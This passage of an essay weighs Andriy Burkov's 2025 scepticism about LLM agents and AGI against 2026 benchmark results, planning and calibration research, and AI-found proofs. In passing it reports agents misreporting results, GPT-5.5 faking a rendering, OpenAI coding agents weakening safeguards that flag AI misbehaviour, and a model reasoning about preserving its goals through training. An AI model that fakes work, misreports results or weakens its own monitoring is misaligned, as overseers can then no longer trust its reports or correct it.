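These figures also allow a rough test of the argument that errors accumulate. If a fatal mistake were equally likely in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. A rate of 46% would fall to 21%, but OpenAI reported 35%. METR's figures for GPT-5 differ from a constant error rate in the same way. At a constant rate, GPT-5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 44 minutes, about a third of its 50% horizon. METR measured 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than a constant error rate would predict.

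The kind of task an agent gets seems to matter more than the task's length. At OpenAI, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. This pattern is closer to Burkov's worry about distribution, although agents can also fail because a task is difficult for anyone or because the instructions are vague. OpenAI, unlike its customers, can inspect its own training data, but it still had to count successes to find these rates.

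The research group Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, grading the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but they stress that every task would have gone back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. An early mistake had gone uncorrected and become the main result, as Burkov's argument would suggest.

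Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Even the best test results did not mean that a model could do the job, which is similar to Burkov's complaint about tests. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

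Agents succeed less often at freelance work, but their success rate has risen steeply. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the improvement may come from a better setup, in which a second agent criticizes the work like a demanding client and the first revises it. Under the formula, this kind of checking improves the odds of success, but the checker has to examine the part of the work that contains the error. The Decoder describes a rendering that GPT-5.5 faked, which a reviewer could expose only by opening the 3D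 model and inspecting its geometry.

People disagree about how much benchmarks overstate agents' usefulness. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while projections from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam's projections depend on a conversion from one benchmark to another, and some tasks that employees give agents may be impossible as stated. A large gap is still plausible because benchmark designers choose tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

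None of this settles Burkov's intranet example. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, taking about 40 minutes a task. That is much better than the failure Burkov predicted, but the model still failed more than a quarter of the test, and few companies would let an agent with that record work unsupervised in their payroll system.

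### Teams of agents

Burkov was most confident in his prediction about multi-agent systems. He said building them was "a recipe for disaster" until single agents were as reliable as people.

Small teams of agents have still been useful. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest score recorded up to then on the Remote Labor Index with a team of two, a worker and a critic. This setup can help without anyone debugging either agent, because the revised work only needs to be better than the first draft. Burkov, however, was thinking of 20 or 50 agents working together. In September 2026, Fortune reported that a few users seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly.

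Burkov described how people protect a larger team against its members' mistakes. Because individuals are unreliable, opening a secure door may require two guards to turn separate keys at the same moment, with the keyholes too far apart for one person to turn both. If each guard fails 15% of the time, independently of the other, both fail only about 2% of the time. The second key adds little protection if the same trick fools both guards.

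Two LLM agents may well share blind spots. The Decoder points out that an AI judge has the same limits as the AI workers it evaluates. A critic that looked only at GPT-5.5's faked image would have approved it. The Remote Labor Index uses human judges. Agents can also interfere with the checking. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes.

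Burkov objected instead that nobody could trace a team's errors. But nobody will think to trace an error that the reviewer cannot see. The 80% catch rate that made a 15-step job feasible is therefore hard to count on when both the worker and the checker are LLMs, and a company that relies on such a pair needs to measure how often they go wrong together.

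## What Burkov thinks AGI would require, and how far off it is

Burkov did not expect agents to stay unreliable forever. He told SuperDataScience that people could hand work to agents without worrying once the agents were something like AGI, which people could trust as they would an ordinary person. As far as he knew, nobody had a clear idea how to build that.

### Neither late nor never

When Krohn asked for a timeline, Burkov gave no date and compared saying we may have AGI in the future to saying we may have teleportation.

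Burkov thought the most basic question was still unanswered, which left nothing to base an estimate on. The missing idea could turn up next year or in two centuries. His view therefore differs from a prediction that AGI will arrive late. Someone who says "ten years", as Karpathy did, must have some idea of what problems remain and how fast people are solving them. AGI arriving in 2030 wouldn't contradict Burkov's view, and each year without AGI adds little support for it. The view would be weakened if a developer had a route to AGI that works, which Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had.

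Burkov did not call AGI impossible. His comparison with teleportation makes it sound less plausible than he thinks it is, since nobody has ever seen anything teleport, whereas general intelligence exists in people. As he pointed out, evolution changed something between our ancestors and us, so such a change can happen. The host's summary of his mid-2025 podcast interview is more pessimistic, describing fully autonomous agents as a long way off and perhaps unachievable.

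Burkov thinks highly of LLMs as tools. In another 2025 interview, Pondering AI's *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov*, he described spending a weekend using an LLM to build an application to help translate his book into French. The application sent the text to a model a few paragraphs at a time, checked what came back and let him correct it. It also had billing and user accounts. He thought LLMs were reliable on perhaps 80% or 90% of basic questions, and were the nearest substitute for people who can't phone a professor. But he would have bet against an LLM writing a driver for unusual hardware, because little such code is online.

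Burkov also named abilities that he thought AGI would need and LLMs lacked. That is useful because the term "AGI" is vague. By March 2026 Huang was saying "We've achieved AGI", while people still disagreed about what that meant, as Kahn reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026).

### Planning

Burkov said the biggest difference between humans and other animals is that humans can plan over an infinite horizon. Other animals also use tools. Crows, for example, drop nuts on the road and wait for cars to crack them. An ape that needs a stick to reach a banana will sleep with the stick under its belly because it expects to want a banana tomorrow, but if no bananas appear for three or four days, it throws the stick away. A human would keep the stick just in case, and humans also cut their use of plastic for the sake of people not yet born. Burkov thought that finding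 out what makes us "planners for infinity" would probably be the biggest breakthrough, and would bring AGI one step closer.

Krohn suggested that the answer might lie in the prefrontal cortex, and that AI might need distinct modules like a brain's instead of one uniform network. Burkov agreed in passing but proposed no design.

Burkov's old field has a precise version of this idea in γ, the weight of each round relative to the one before in the repeated games described earlier. If a round is a day, a banana five days away is worth γ⁵ of a banana today, which is 3% when γ is 0.5 and 95% when γ is 0.99. The ape may care little about next week, or it may have concluded that the bananas are gone for good. Giving a machine an infinite horizon is easy, and Burkov's own algorithms had one. Working out what might happen outside a game with fixed rules, and what to keep in preparation, is much harder.

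Burkov made a stronger claim about LLMs, saying that they cannot plan at all because they only react to what they receive. On Pondering AI he explained that a model starting a summary "doesn't know where it will end". It draws each word from a set of likely ones, so if it draws "tomato" where the document had "potato", it has to carry on about tomatoes. He said reasoning models do better because they can first collect facts and alternative phrasings in their written-out steps.

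Anthropic published evidence against this in the same month as the SuperDataScience interview. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), its researchers traced signals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model without reasoning training, while it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, a signal for the word "rabbit" was active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that signal, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a signal for "green", it wrote one that led up to "green". These interventions are stronger evidence than the first observation because they show that the model used the signal to build the line toward a planned ending.

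A rhyme is only a few words away, though, and the researchers wrote that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The study still refutes the claim that LLMs never plan. The better evidence for planning over longer spans is the week-long software tasks that agents could finish by late 2026, since a week's work requires keeping track of a goal and putting steps in order. But those tasks came with instructions and an end point, whereas the human in Burkov's story keeps the stick for a task that nobody has set.

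### Goals

Burkov next objected that an LLM agent has no agency of its own. Its goal is a sentence in the prompt, he argued, and "this agency didn't come from the agent itself, it came from you".

On Pondering AI he contrasted such agents with the definition in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. In his paraphrase, an agent acts in an environment, knows which actions it can take, and uses feedback to choose the best next one. He said that an LLM that someone has merely declared an agent can rephrase its goal, but only because it learned to repeat text. He was all but certain that such an LLM, sent to buy a replacement tractor part from a supplier who describes the part differently, would buy something for a BMW.

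The textbook definition doesn't support Burkov as well as he thought. It requires an agent to choose well by some measure, but the agent doesn't have to invent that measure. A chess program's designer, for example, decides that winning is good. DeepSeek's training method, which Burkov admired, also fits the definition fairly well, since the model adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. The tractor example is about out-of-distribution problems. A human purchasing clerk also gets the goal from an employer, and one who had never seen a tractor might also buy the wrong part.

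According to the summary of the mid-2025 podcast, Burkov wanted agents to have self-motivation and their own goals, rather than just simulate a desire somebody had described to them. An observation by the safety lab Apollo Research comes closer to this than any of Burkov's examples. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo reported that a Chinese model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

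That is hard to reconcile with a system that only reacts, because the model considered consequences far beyond its immediate task. It is still not an example of a self-made goal, because the model described the goals as its developers'. The evidence is also text that the model wrote while reasoning, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a growing body of research that casts doubt on whether such text faithfully represents the model's internal processes.

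Burkov never explained why AGI would need goals of its own. A system that could do any intellectual work people gave it would meet most definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, without having goals of its own. He also wanted agents that would not launch nuclear missiles overnight, so it is odd that he asked for a system that follows its own goals.

### Knowing what one does not know

People can sense the limits of their knowledge. Burkov's example was Krohn, who, if asked about galaxies, might say that planets go around stars and then suggest talking to a specialist. Burkov said LLMs have no mechanism for noticing that a question goes beyond their training data.

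A few days before the interview, he had asked OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini whether his new book, which was too recent to be in its training data, was any good. (In the transcript he names his first book, but he clearly meant the new one.) In its visible reasoning, the model wrote that this was probably a new book, that it had little information about it, and that Burkov had a great reputation. It then answered that the book was very good and praised by experts and readers, without indicating that this was a guess.

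Burkov took this as proof that the model couldn't tell knowledge from speculation. But if the reasoning text is accurate, the model recognized its ignorance and gave the user an invented review without saying so. In that case, the model had the ability Burkov thought it lacked, and the fault lies in how it learned to answer. If the reasoning text is inaccurate, the test shows only that the review was invented.

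The Anthropic study offers a likely explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a signal for declining to answer is on by default, and signals for a familiar name switch it off, so the model declines to answer questions about people whose names are unfamiliar. But when asked to name a paper by Karpathy, it named a famous one he didn't work on. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model lacked information about his papers. Although o3-mini is a different company's model, the same fault would account for Burkov's result, because his name was well known but his new book was not.

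Burkov had seen signs of something similar from the outside. He said some developers, especially Chinese ones, trained their models to answer questions about celebrities but to say they didn't know obscure names. When he asked one such model who Andriy Burkov was, it replied that it had never heard of him. He then asked who wrote *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, and it gave his name. Burkov called such training a hack. Krohn complained that Claude had begun to warn him that a topic was niche when he didn't think it was. Burkov also found that older reasoning models gave way when he told them they were wrong, while newer ones often made up further falsehoods to defend the first.

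On Pondering AI, he said that even if an LLM attached a certainty score to its answers, the score would be "arbitrarily wrong". He argued that neural networks trained to classify things usually give 90% to 98% certainty whether or not they are right.

Researchers test this by checking *calibration*. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it rates 90% certain are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already shown that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the training that made it a chatbot, and much less so afterward. The network contained useful information about its own uncertainty, and later training damaged that information.

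Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess when they are unsure. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a three-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

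OpenAI's article on the paper compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model would score −4.

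So developers can train a model to decline questions it would get wrong, which Burkov doubted, with the loss of few correct answers. But of every hundred questions, the newer model still answered 48 and got 26 of those wrong. The questions are hard by design, and a person who knew when to send Krohn to a specialist would have declined many more of them. LLMs do have some sense of their own ignorance, contrary to what Burkov said, but he was right that nobody could rely on it.

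### Proofs that no training data contained

Burkov recalled on Pondering AI that when ChatGPT first came out, people thought it might give answers that no one else could think of. He said we now understand that LLMs "are limited to the data set on which they were trained". He compared them to an image classifier that always misidentifies an animal it has never seen a picture of. If an LLM wrote a proof for a scientific paper, he said, the scientist would have to read every step and might end up proving the theorem without it.

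Events in the autumn of 2026 contradicted this. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that its AI had found (*How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, The New York Times, 2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination means checking up to 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis held that the time needed must still grow exponentially with *n*. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the result came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October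 2026), and said a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). People had a larger share in this proof. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

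The comparison with the image classifier fails because no training data contained these proofs, which nobody had found before. An LLM may still depend on its training data for methods and background, as a mathematician depends on a library.

Other parts of Burkov's account fit the results well. In April 2025 he said that reasoning training works where a computer can score the answer, and a Lean proof is the purest case. Lean also makes up for the weakness he found in o3-mini, because the checker rejects false proofs that the model fails to detect. No comparable checker exists for a book review or a hiring plan. Burkov also advised people to use LLMs in their own fields of expertise, and Alpöge did so, although the 3-SAT algorithm shows that an expert's guidance is not always necessary.

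Reliability outside mathematics is the requirement that LLMs are furthest from meeting. Burkov asked only that AGI be as reliable as a person. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, wants AGI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, and does not accept "people make that mistake too" as an excuse. A machine-checked proof meets even Marcus's standard of reliability, but in November 2026 no model that Epoch tested on its own staff's work met Burkov's.

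The proofs weaken Burkov's claim that nobody has a clear route to AGI. The approach he called limited, an LLM with reasoning training, has gone much further than he suggested it could, and a developer can now reasonably propose to continue with it. But the developer still cannot point to a way of training models on work that no computer can score. Burkov does not seem to have publicly announced any change of mind. His fullest known statements on AGI are his 2025 interviews, which all came before the proofs.
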